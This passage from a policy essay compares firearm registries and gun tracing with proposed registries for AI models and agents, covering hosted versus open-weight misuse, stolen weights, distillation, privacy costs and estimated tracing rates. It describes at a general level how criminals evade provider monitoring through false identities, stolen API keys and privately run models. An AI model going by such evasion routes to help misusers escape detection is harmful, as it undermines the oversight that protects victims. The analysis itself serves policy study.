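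A false name on an account doesn't always protect the user, because logs also record what the user did. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as computing undergraduates in Hunan, and found that one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but such details seem more likely to have come from the group's activity than from a sign-up form.

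### Foreign providers, stolen weights and smuggled chips

A registration duty has little force against a provider that the government can't punish. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But a small foreign service with no assets in Europe has much less reason to comply than a company with offices and customers there. Even a provider that registers may give a name that reveals little. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

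This gap resembles the flow of guns from states with looser laws, such as from Indiana into Chicago. But a gun has to be in Chicago to be fired there, so police have a chance of recovering it. Someone can use an AI system on a server abroad to defraud people in Chicago, and local police may never have an object to trace.

Stolen weights are like guns that burglars take from a shop, but the theft can be harder to detect. After the burglary in Glenville, New York, the dealer could count the missing guns. Copying a developer's weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not learn of the theft until the copy appears somewhere. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama models online about a week after Meta announced that it would share them with approved researchers. That leak was public, but a thief who kept the weights private might never be discovered.

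Thefts of the strongest models seem to be rare so far, so there is limited evidence about them. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers these models "highly resilient to direct compromise". Anthropic describes a group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

A competitor can also copy many of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and guns have no real counterpart to it. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba. A distilled model is a new model under a new developer's name, so a model registry would treat it as unrelated to the original. It also doesn't inherit the original's safeguards.

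Smuggled chips are the closest match to smuggled guns, because a chip is a physical object with its own identifier. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Unlike a gun, a smuggled chip can serve many users at once, anywhere in the world. But smuggled chips mostly affect who can train or host large models.

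### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best downloadable (open-weight) models are about three months behind hosted ones by the most recent measurement, so people who run them privately matter much more than they would if the gap were years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how much earlier a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

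The gap between closed and open-weight models grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. For those 64 days, people who wanted a model as capable as Kimi had to use a closed one.

Hacking ability has spread more slowly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the results may exaggerate what any of these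 models could do against a well-defended company, though this affects the comparison between them less. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a similar gap for Zhipu's newer model, GLM-5.3.

| Published | Source | Ability compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average since January |
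| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days, or 64 at release |

These figures don't establish a trend, because they come from different tests. AISI's own measurements did show the gap narrowing from the 6–10 months seen for most of 2025. As Raschka notes, AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. That matters little here, because ordinary criminals can't use unreleased models.

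### How long would a registry cover an ability?

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a hosted model becomes the first that can carry out some new kind of cyberattack. If downloadable models catch up after the lag Barry measured, then until July anyone who wants to use this ability will need an account with the provider, either their own or a stolen one, and will leave a trail there. After that, a criminal could download a model with the same ability, but might have to rent chips to run it, so a cloud company could still have a customer record. If the ability reached home computers a year after it first appeared, a criminal could use it from January 2028 without leaving a record at any AI or cloud company.

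A registry of hosted systems could therefore cover the newest and most demanding kinds of misuse fairly well, but each for only a few months. Writing a convincing scam message takes much less capability, and downloadable models have been able to do it for years. The registry would cover only scammers who chose a hosted model anyway, and it could not regain coverage later because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

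Sometimes a registry would cover misusers for almost no time before they could run a capable model privately. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic at first gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. About five months later, GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Few criminals probably had an account for Mythos Preview, so some may have first got this ability from a model they could run privately.

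The lag is still valuable because it gives defenders time. Those with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An attack that relies on one of them won't work on a computer whose owner has installed the fix, even if the attacker's model is as capable as ever. By contrast, a 30-year-old pistol is usually about as dangerous as it was when new.

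But owners have to install the fixes in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A criminal can use a six-month-old model instead of the best one if it is good enough.

### Which systems do known misusers choose?

Most of the misuse that AI companies have reported in detail took place through hosted accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September 2026 report also describes misuse by spies, extortion gangs and propaganda networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that state-backed groups and criminals still use commercially available models. It gives the example of a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to check and test known software flaws.

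We can't conclude from known cases that most misusers have accounts, because providers can't see or report what people do with models running on their own computers. In an invented example, 1,000 criminals use AI, half through hosted accounts and half on their own machines. Providers catch 20% of the account holders, or 100 people. Police and security researchers discover the AI use of only 2% of the others, or ten people. About 91% of the known cases would then involve hosted models, although the true share is 50%.

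A case from Google shows how private use could be missing from the statistics. In May 2026 its investigators reported an attack tool that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular program for managing computer systems. The style of the code convinced them that criminals had used AI to find the flaw and write the tool. They didn't think the criminals had used Google's model, Gemini, and they named no other. It may have been a competitor's hosted model or a downloaded one. They found the case by examining the tool, and would have missed it if they had relied only on Gemini's logs.

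Providers also miss misuse on their own systems. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. It says the cases it publishes are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, so they can't show what ordinary offenders do.

Researchers could get better evidence by starting from crimes instead of user accounts. They could ask convicted fraudsters and hackers which AI systems they used, much as the prisoner surveys asked about guns. Police could also record which models they find on seized computers. Both methods would include offenders whom no provider had noticed.

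### Why would anyone use a model that keeps logs?

Reporting bias can't explain all the evidence that criminals use hosted models, because many go to the trouble of stealing keys, opening thousands of false accounts and paying resellers when they could download a capable model for free. Chocron and colleagues think malicious operators choose hosted models, as other users do, because these models are easy to use and more capable.

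Even some services that sell AI to criminals rely on commercial models. In February 2026 Google described one such underground service that claimed to have its own model. Some attackers use a hosting company even when the model is open-weight. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that got its commands from an open-weight model through Hugging Face's online service. The team tentatively linked the malware to a Russian state group.

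Criminals also make careless mistakes. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network. Similar carelessness makes gun records more useful. About 7% of American prisoners who had a gun during their offence had bought it from a dealer in their own name.

However, offenders may not worry much about logs because so few of them have been arrested. If registration led to more arrests, more of them would probably switch to private models, and price wouldn't stop them. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The main drawbacks would be using a model a few months behind the most advanced ones and having to set it up.

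Many misusers could accept that sacrifice. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic partly credits its safeguards, but the offenders also managed with weaker models, such as Opus 4.6. By June 2026, GLM-5.2, which can be downloaded, was about as good as Opus 4.6 at AISI's short hacking tasks. By that summer, some of the hackers could probably have done much the same work with a downloaded model, but they still used Claude.

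## What do registries cost in privacy and liberty?

Most people who register a gun never misuse it, and the people investigators most want to find often don't register. A registry's burdens on privacy and liberty therefore fall largely on people who have done nothing wrong. Americans have fought over these burdens in gun registration for half a century. Similar objections apply to AI registries, whose records can reveal much more.

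### What American law forbids

In the late 1970s the Carter administration proposed that gun businesses report their sales every quarter. Congress used ATF's budget to block the proposal, and Congress still forbids the agency to spend money on centralising dealers' sales records. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 added a broader ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, new rules under the main federal gun law cannot transfer dealers' records to a government facility or establish "any system of registration" for guns, owners or sales.

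A 1993 law also forbids agencies from using the FBI's background checks on gun buyers to build a registry, except of people barred from having guns. Since fiscal year 2004, Congress has required the FBI to destroy approved buyers' identifying details within 24 hours.

The Tiahrt amendments keep detailed trace data from journalists and most researchers, though ATF may share it with police and prosecutors. Giffords' *Federal Law on Tiahrt Amendments* adds that private parties can't use trace data as evidence in civil cases, so cities that sue gun makers and dealers have lost an important source of evidence. In January 2026 a federal court ruled against Baltimore in a dispute over the data, holding that the amendments deny ATF the money to release it and stop courts from ordering its release, according to Everytown Law's *Obtaining Data from ATF and Defendants in Discovery*.

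Supporters of the amendments say that secrecy protects undercover officers, informants and witnesses, but not all police have agreed. Senator Dick Durbin, who opposes the amendments, noted in February 2026 that the International Association of Chiefs of Police had previously called for an end to the limits on local and state police.

### Is ATF's archive already a registry?

ATF's archive of records from closed gun dealers held about 1.3 billion images in 2025, and ATF estimates that 500 million of them are more than 20 years old.

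Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights lobby, says that this archive is an illegal registry. Its senior vice president told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony* (Pratt, 2026) that each sales form links a name and address to a particular gun. He argues that a government that banned the gun could use the forms to find its owners, and that a hacker could use them as a list of targets. Pratt also quotes ATF admitting that it can't tell how many traces lead to a successful prosecution. He wants Congress to have the archive destroyed, and says that the proper retention period is zero years.

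ATF rejects the charge. In *Questions for the Record from Senator Lee for Robert Cekada*, his written answers to senators before he became ATF's director, Cekada (2026) said that the agency holds the records because Congress requires closed dealers to surrender them. He said ATF uses them to trace guns in criminal investigations and takes great care to ensure that nobody can search them by name.

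Critics doubt that this protection would last. Tuccille (2026), in *The ATF Created a Backdoor Gun Registry. Lawmakers Want an Explanation*, cites a Gun Owners of America report that concluded from internal documents that ATF had switched off name searches but could switch them back on. ATF says that staff can't search the images through character recognition.

Even if ATF is right, the technical obstacle to searching by name is small. Commercial services that turn images into searchable text charge roughly a dollar per 1,000 pages, so converting all 1.3 billion images might cost about $1.3 million. Handwriting and faded paper would cause errors, but the main obstacle is the law, which Congress could change.

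Critics exaggerate what the archive contains. Its images can't be counted as guns or owners, since one sale can fill several pages, and many of the buyers have since sold their guns, moved or died. Tuccille, who strongly objects to the archive, concedes that it would be a mess to use as a registry. Still, it is a central file that leads from a serial number to a name, so gun owners have good reason to ask what protects it.

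Gun-control groups and their allies would rather make such records easier to use. Three House Democrats told Cekada in a May letter that letting dealers discard old records would make crimes harder to solve (Rep. Summer Lee's office, 2026). Giffords goes further, saying that sales records are most useful in a central database that keeps them permanently. This helps explain why gun-rights groups don't trust assurances that the archive will never become a full registry.

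### Have governments used registries to confiscate guns?

The confiscation argument is about what a later government might do with the list, since a registry doesn't itself take away anybody's gun. The table shows some relevant cases.

| Place and date | What the authorities did | Had owners registered the guns? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, since 1934 | Registered machine guns and let owners keep them | Yes |
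| New York City, 1991 | Banned many semi-automatic rifles and shotguns | Yes |
| Australia, 1996–97 | Banned most semi-automatic long guns and bought back about 650,000 guns | Only in some states |
| New Orleans, 2005 | Seized guns from residents after Hurricane Katrina | No |
| New Zealand, 2019 | Banned most semi-automatic guns and bought back about 60,000 | Mostly not |
| Canada, since 2020 | Banned many semi-automatic models and offered compensation | Some of them |

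New York City is the best American example for Pratt's side. The city began registering rifles and shotguns in the 1960s and, he says, promised never to use the list to take guns from honest citizens. After the 1991 ban, police wrote to more than 2,000 registered owners, telling them to surrender any banned guns, disable them, or take them out of the city. Pratt quotes a 1992 newspaper report that police raided the home of a Staten Island man who had refused to comply.

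Canada's ban covered both registered and unregistered guns, so it shows how much records help a government find owners. AR-15 rifles were registered, so the government could write to each owner. But it had destroyed its records of ordinary long guns after 2012, so for banned models in that group it has largely had to rely on owners to come forward.

Governments can also confiscate guns without a registry. Queensland and Tasmania didn't register ordinary long guns before Australia's ban, and Louisiana had no registry when the New Orleans police confiscated guns. Without records, though, it is harder to know how well a ban has worked. In New Zealand, estimates of the number of newly banned guns ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the 60,000 owners handed in could have been nearly all of them or only a quarter.

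The federal machine-gun registry is evidence that registration does not inevitably lead to confiscation. Congress banned civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns in 1986, but people who had registered older ones could keep and sell them.

Pratt also lists countries, including Germany and Cambodia, where strict gun laws came before genocide. The Nazis did disarm Jews, and existing police records probably helped them. But his list leaves out the many democracies that have registered guns for decades without anything similar happening, so it can't show that registration makes genocide more likely. The other cases support a more modest claim, that a registry makes confiscation easier and more thorough, mainly against owners who obeyed the law.

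One purpose of registration is to let officials confiscate guns from people who have lost the right to have them, for example after a conviction or a restraining order. California finds these people by comparing its gun records with court records, and in recent years its list has included more than 20,000 people. To do this, officials must be able to look up a person's guns by name, which is the ability that gun-rights groups fear.

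Distrust also leaves gaps in a registry. In 2023 ATF decided that many pistols with a stabilising brace were legally short-barrelled rifles, and gave owners four months to register them without paying the usual tax. It received about 250,000 applications, although it had estimated that Americans owned at least three million braces. Not every owner who didn't register was defying the rule, since some removed the brace and others waited for the courts, which later threw the rule out.

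### When the lists become public

In December 2012, nine days after the Sandy Hook school shooting in Connecticut, The Journal News published an online map of handgun permit holders in two suburban counties north of New York City. The newspaper had obtained their names and addresses lawfully, through public-records requests. Permit holders complained that burglars could use the map to find guns, and that abusive former partners could use it to find their victims. A local politician linked a burglary to the map, but there was no proof that the burglars had used it. The newspaper took the map down in January 2013, after New York passed a law that let permit holders keep their details private.

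Better evidence comes from Tennessee. *Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022) examines burglaries in Memphis after a newspaper put a searchable list of handgun carry permit holders online. Burglaries fell in areas with many permit holders and rose in areas with few. Burglars apparently used the list to avoid armed households, so part of the harm fell on people who weren't on it.

In June 2022, California's justice department accidentally exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. Its new website for gun statistics let visitors download data including the applicants' names, birth dates and home addresses. The state took the site down within a day, but by then people had downloaded the data roughly 2,700 times. An outside law firm that investigated the leak blamed poor training and oversight, and found no sign that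 anyone had released the data deliberately.

The trace-data releases that a House subcommittee examined in May 2026 exposed businesses rather than gun owners. The House Oversight Committee's *Second Amendment Must be Safeguarded Against Overreach* (2026), a summary from the Republican majority, says ATF named more than 1,300 gun businesses in response to a freedom-of-information request and helped gun-control groups map gun shops. Cekada blamed the improper disclosures on staff shortages and outdated software. He said they were unintentional and that ATF had disciplined no one.

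ATF also released protected trace data to Gun Owners of America, one of its fiercest critics, and a gag order then stopped the group from sharing it, according to NRA-ILA's *New ATF Director Tells Congress Agency Committed to Rebuilding Trust* (2026). Gun Owners of America's *ATF’s Repeated Violations of the Tiahrt Amendments Cannot Go Unpunished* alleges that ATF employees have intentionally violated the Tiahrt amendments at least twice.

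The group also fears that activists will use trace counts to harass large shops, which appear in many traces because they sell many guns. Cekada agrees that such shops often keep their records in order. But publicity can also help prevent crime, as it seems to have done at the Milwaukee shop that changed its sales practices, and secrecy about dealers gives up that benefit. Keeping buyers' names from the public barely hinders tracing, because police can still see them.

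### Registration and self-incrimination

Registration can also force people who are already breaking the law to incriminate themselves. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, someone who had acquired an unregistered sawn-off shotgun had to register it, which amounted to a confession. In Haynes v. United States (1968), the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that the government could not punish a person for failing to register such a gun, or for possessing it unregistered, if he properly claimed his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination.

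The ruling was narrower than some opponents of registration suggest when they say it exempts criminals from gun registries while everyone else has to comply. Later in 1968 Congress moved the duty to register to the maker, importer or seller, who has to register the gun to its new owner. It also barred prosecutors from using the registration papers as evidence of the registrant's earlier or simultaneous offences. The Supreme Court upheld the revised system in 1971, in United States v. Freed.

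An AI registry could run into the same problem if it required people to register stolen models, or agents they had built for fraud. A duty to register every agent before using it would probably avoid the problem, since most people who complied wouldn't be admitting to a crime. Companies couldn't raise the objection, because only individuals have the right against self-incrimination.

### A registry that the government stopped enforcing

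In July 2025 Congress cut the National Firearms Act's $200 tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled guns and some other weapons. Courts had long upheld the act as a use of Congress's power to tax. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, James Hendrix, ruled that the act's registration rules for these items could not stand without the tax.

The ruling protected only the parties to the case. But the Justice Department chose not to appeal, and on 9 October it announced that it would stop enforcing the rules more broadly, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). Owners must still register machine guns and "destructive devices", such as grenades. The old process still applies in about 15 states whose own laws depend on it.

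The registry already listed about 6.9 million silencers, according to Lickenbrock (2026) in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, an article for Everytown's news site. Dealers still have to check buyers and record sales, so police can trace a new silencer from a shop as they would an ordinary gun. But ATF no longer requires people who make silencers at home to mark or register them. In *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”*, Lickenbrock (2026) expects this to lead to more untraceable silencers.

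People who skip registration are taking a legal risk. ATF warns that enforcement could resume, that unregistered items would then be contraband, and that federal law generally doesn't let owners register them later.

Congress has never repealed the registration rules, but a tax cut, one court ruling and a Justice Department decision were enough to make much of a 92-year-old registry voluntary. A new AI registry, with fewer established supporters, could stop being mandatory at least as easily. Even if a later government revived it, it would lack entries from the years in between.

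### What AI records reveal

A gun record shows that someone bought a gun, while an AI company's logs can show what a person fears, believes or is working on, in their own words. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be around 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. Other users' logs contain unpublished novels, legal problems and their employers' source code.

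A registry entry could contain only a name and an account or agent number, without any of the contents of the logs. But the number helps investigators only if it links the name to the logs, so the registry would make everything in those logs easier to connect to a person.

Some people have good reasons to use AI anonymously. A nurse who wants to know how to report her hospital for fraud may not ask a chatbot if she has to show her passport. American law protects some kinds of anonymity. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958) the Supreme Court refused to make a civil rights group give the state its membership list, and in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995) it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. It is unclear how far these rulings would protect private questions to a chatbot. A voluntary scheme such as Estonia's still allows anonymous use, but criminals can stay out of it.

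In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to check the identity of people who posted. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from the company that ran two of the country's most popular sites. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012, finding no significant fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. Strict identity checks on AI accounts could likewise push users towards foreign providers or models run on their own machines, and many of those users would only want privacy.

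AI companies and identity checkers have already exposed sensitive records. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. That October the messaging service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

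Courts can also put old records to new uses. In May 2025, a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The order applied to new chats until September. The court later told OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Few of the people who wrote them could have expected this.

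### Open-source developers and free speech

Registration is a minor task for a company with lawyers, but a bigger one for a volunteer who adapts an open-weight model at weekends. Registering a million adapted models at an hour each would take about 500 working years, mostly spent recording harmless projects. A volunteer might also worry that police would call him whenever a stranger misused his model, much as they call a gun's first buyer.

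The European Union's high threshold for notification exempts most volunteers. Under guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A fraudster's lightly modified model therefore stays off the list. This makes little difference to tracing, since the entry wouldn't name the model's users anyway.

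American developers could also argue that registration violates their freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

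This protection has limits. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any ideas it expressed. Model weights may get less protection than source code, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers.

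The outcome would probably also depend on what the registry required. If developers only had to give an agency their name and address, the requirement would resemble ordinary company registration. If they couldn't publish a model until an official had accepted the entry, it would be much more like the licensing in Bernstein's case. The proposal from McKernon and colleagues falls between the two because it requires notice but not approval.

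### What would safeguards cost in tracing?

Under ATF's ban on name searches, police can find out who bought a gun they recovered, but not which guns a particular journalist owns. The ban hinders ordinary traces little, because police start with the gun. It is more of a hindrance when they start with a person, because they can't search the archive for every gun that a known straw purchaser bought, or for guns belonging to a man whose wife has just obtained a restraining order.

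The equivalent for AI would be to search logs for a harmful act instead of a customer's name. A provider could look for a signed request, a stolen key or a canary within a narrow time window. This protects privacy less than ATF's rule does, because the provider may have to search everyone's conversations and a reviewer may have to read many innocent ones. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, stricter matching left fewer innocent conversations to review but also missed more of the marked conversations.

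Another safeguard is to divide the records among several parties, as the American system does with the records of dealers still in business. This usually makes searches slower. Tuccille notes that after the Butler shooting, investigators traced the rifle in about 30 minutes using records that ATF already held from a closed shop. But that request was urgent, and divided records can also be searched quickly if companies let ATF look up serial numbers electronically.

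For AI, one company could verify customers' identities while the AI provider kept the conversation logs, with only a code linking the two sets of records. A hacker would have to break into both companies to connect names with conversations. Investigators would need both companies to cooperate and to keep their records long enough. The AI provider might also fail to notice that one person had opened hundreds of accounts, unless the verifier always gave that person the same code.

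A registry could also require police to get a court order before they learn a name, which they don't need for a gun trace. If they did, and each order took a judge half an hour, the 614,995 traces ATF conducted in fiscal year 2024 would have needed about 150 full-time judges. AI companies can reserve the strictest requirement for the most revealing records. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before giving American police the content of chats, but to accept a subpoena for basic account details. US law also lets providers disclose records without an order in life-threatening emergencies, which avoids the most dangerous delays.

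A warrant protects people less when police don't yet have a suspect's name. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known case of federal agents using a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. The agents were investigating child-abuse websites, and the suspect had described the prompts to an undercover agent. Their request was narrow because they knew what he had typed. A warrant to identify everyone who had asked about a general subject could expose thousands of innocent people.

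Of the safeguards, audits interfere least with tracing. The Government Accountability Office's *Firearms Data* (2016) examined four ATF systems that hold information about gun buyers. The image archive complied with the ban on centralising dealers' records, but two other systems had sometimes broken it. One of them had kept closed dealers' electronic records on a single ATF server. In the fourth system, the office found more than 10,000 buyers' names that ATF should have deleted after two years. ATF corrected these problems, but some of them very late. It cancelled one unlawful programme in 2009 but didn't delete the data until 2016.

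An AI provider's audit trail would record which employee or officer searched the logs, and why. This would discourage staff from looking up a former partner, and it would require little more of investigators than entering a reason. But an audit trail can't undo a leak, and in California investigators could count the downloads but not get the copies back.

Deletion has the clearest drawback. Before the 24-hour deletion rule, the FBI could keep records of approved gun buyers for up to 90 days. In a 2002 report, GAO found that over six months the FBI had used these records to start 235 attempts to recover guns from people who should have failed the check. It couldn't have started 228 of them (97%) if it had destroyed the records the next day. Rep. Quigley's office argues that the 24-hour rule also makes it nearly impossible to catch dealers who falsify their records.

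AI companies can keep some records longer than others. Under terms announced in 2025, Anthropic normally deletes a consumer's chats within 30 days if the consumer doesn't let it train models on them, but it can keep chats that break its rules for up to two years. The longer period preserves the records most likely to matter, if the company's filters detect the misuse.

Lawsuits can override any of these dates. One prevented ATF from purging old records of multiple gun sales until September 2019, just as the copyright case kept OpenAI from deleting chats. An AI company can promise its customers only that it will delete their records on time unless a court orders it to keep them.

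## How much tracing and deterrence should be expected from AI registries?

AI records justify their burdens only if they would catch or discourage enough misusers. Evidence from working registries is scarce. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to say whether digital identities for agents would be effective or practical at scale. Any estimate must therefore combine the attribution chain, experience with gun tracing and registration, and assumptions that readers can change.

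### Guns and AI, link by link

| Link | Guns | Hosted model | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the object | Police have to recover the gun | Victims may not suspect AI, but the provider may notice the misuse | Only victims and police can notice |
| It carries a readable mark | Usually a serial number | Usually none, unless the agent signs its requests | None that a determined user can't remove |
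| The mark leads to a record | In about 80% of traces | Yes, until the provider deletes the log | Only to the model's developer |
| The record names the current holder | Seldom, because guns change hands | Usually, unless someone stole, faked or resold the account | Never |
| The holder is the culprit | Often | Often, unless someone hijacked the agent | No holder to check |

AI misuse can go unnoticed, whereas a shooting is obvious even if the gun is never found. Someone who loses money to a scam may never suspect that AI wrote the messages. The AI provider can partly make up for this because it can see misuse in its own logs as it happens, while a gun dealer can't watch what a customer does with a pistol. Anthropic found the 832 accounts studied in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Those were only some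 of the accounts it banned for hacking that year, chosen because the company knew enough about what they had done.

The identifying mark is the weakest part of tracing for AI. A gun comes with a serial number, and filing it off is a crime, but the text or computer code a model produces usually carries no identifier. An identity system can require an agent to prove its identity once per session, at every call to a service, or with every message. According to He and colleagues, China's system checks identity at every call, but only at services that choose to require proof. Investigators need ordinary evidence for anything an agent does elsewhere.

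Records are more useful for tracing AI misuse than for tracing guns at first, and less useful later. A provider can search its logs electronically, which ATF says it can't do with its scanned sales records. But many providers delete their logs within months, while gun dealers keep sales records for decades.

The biggest advantage of AI registries over firearm records is in identifying the current holder. A gun dealer's record goes out of date at the next private sale, but the provider of a hosted model logs every request, so its records stay current for as long as the customer uses the model. The main exceptions are shared accounts and stolen API keys.

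The last link can fail if someone acts as a straw principal by lending their real identity to another person's agent. A straw purchaser of guns has to fill in a form for every purchase, but He and colleagues point out that a straw principal in the Chinese system passes the identity check once and can then attach any number of agents.

### Which links could each registry repair?

A model registry identifies a developer, much as a serial number identifies a manufacturer. To identify the user, investigators need the provider's account log if the model is hosted, and have no further record to follow if someone downloaded it. The developer may not know about the harm, since providers of general-purpose models typically can't see problems in a particular deployment, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the EU's database of high-risk systems doesn't link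 a system's behaviour to its entry, and probably misses most agents because they fall outside the listed uses.

An agent registry could do more, because a registered agent that signs its requests marks each one with a signature that can be traced to a named person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that expire, cover only specified tasks and can't be transferred between agents. These limits would make a stolen credential less useful. Expiry would also help keep the register current, because owners would have to renew their agents' authority. Without renewal, an agent could keep working long after the employee who set it up had left the company, and the register would still list that employee.

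*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud companies record each customer's verified identity and declared purpose, and that regulators inspect these records along with usage logs. This suits customers who train large models. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that these customers are few, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas people use finished models through huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs. A compute record might identify the company that rented chips to run a chatbot, but not the customer who asked the chatbot to write a scam message.

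### Three cases in numbers

All the percentages in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the result moves. "Found" is the product of the five links.

| Case | Detected | Marked | Recorded | Holder named | Holder responsible | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator, unsigned agent | 90% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 32% |
| Careless operator, registered agent that signs | 90% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 58% |
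| Criminal with a false identity | 50% | 30% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Same criminal, stricter identity checks | 50% | 30% | 80% | 60% | 90% | 6.5% |
| Private group, half of such groups rent chips | 50% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Private group, all such groups rent chips | 50% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 90% | 1.3% |

In the careless case, a retailer's agent checks competitors' prices so often that it knocks a small shop's website offline. The shop's owner notices, but the traffic leads to the AI provider only half the time. The retailer opened its account under its real name, so the later links are strong:

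0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 32%

The mark is the weakest step in tracing, and an agent registry can strengthen it. If every such agent signed its requests, the result would rise to 58%. If only half did, it would be about 45%. Participation may be low without some pressure because, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, deployers will prefer, other things being equal, that their AIs' actions be hard to trace. One answer is to reward registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to give legal protections to deployers who register their agents.

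The criminal in the next case uses a hosted model for romance scams. Someone reports half of the scams and keeps the messages, and police manage to link 30% of those to a session, perhaps with a canary. Identifying the person behind the account is the step most likely to fail, because the fraudster gave a false name. The assumed success rate for this step is 20%, since payment details, internet addresses and careless remarks sometimes reveal who the person is. An agent registry doesn't help, because the fraudster doesn't register. Stricter identity checks that raised the 20% to 60% would triple the result to 6.5%. Even perfect checks would raise it only to 11%, because police would still fail to link most scams to a session.

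Those figures are for a single scam. If a fraudster ran a hundred, police would almost certainly link at least one to the account. They would then have a 20% chance of finding the person behind it and a 90% chance that this person was responsible, or 18% overall. The overall chance would be 89% if each scam gave police an independent 2.2% chance of identifying him, but a false identity that passes one check will probably pass every time. For repeat offenders, the quality of the identity check therefore matters more than how well investigators can trace any single act.

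The private group uses a modified open-weight model to break into companies. Half of such groups rent chips, and cloud companies still have records for 70% of those that do, so a record exists in 35% of cases. If every group rented its chips, the result would double to 1.3%. If every group owned its chips, there would be no cloud records and the result would be zero, however strong the other links were and even with a complete model registry. Police might still catch the group through bank transfers or an informer, as they catch hackers who use no AI.

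### How much misuse would a registry deter?

A registry can deter only the misuse it covers, and it prevents nothing if the people it deters carry on elsewhere. A rough estimate is therefore:

reduction in misuse = share covered × reduction among those covered × share not displaced

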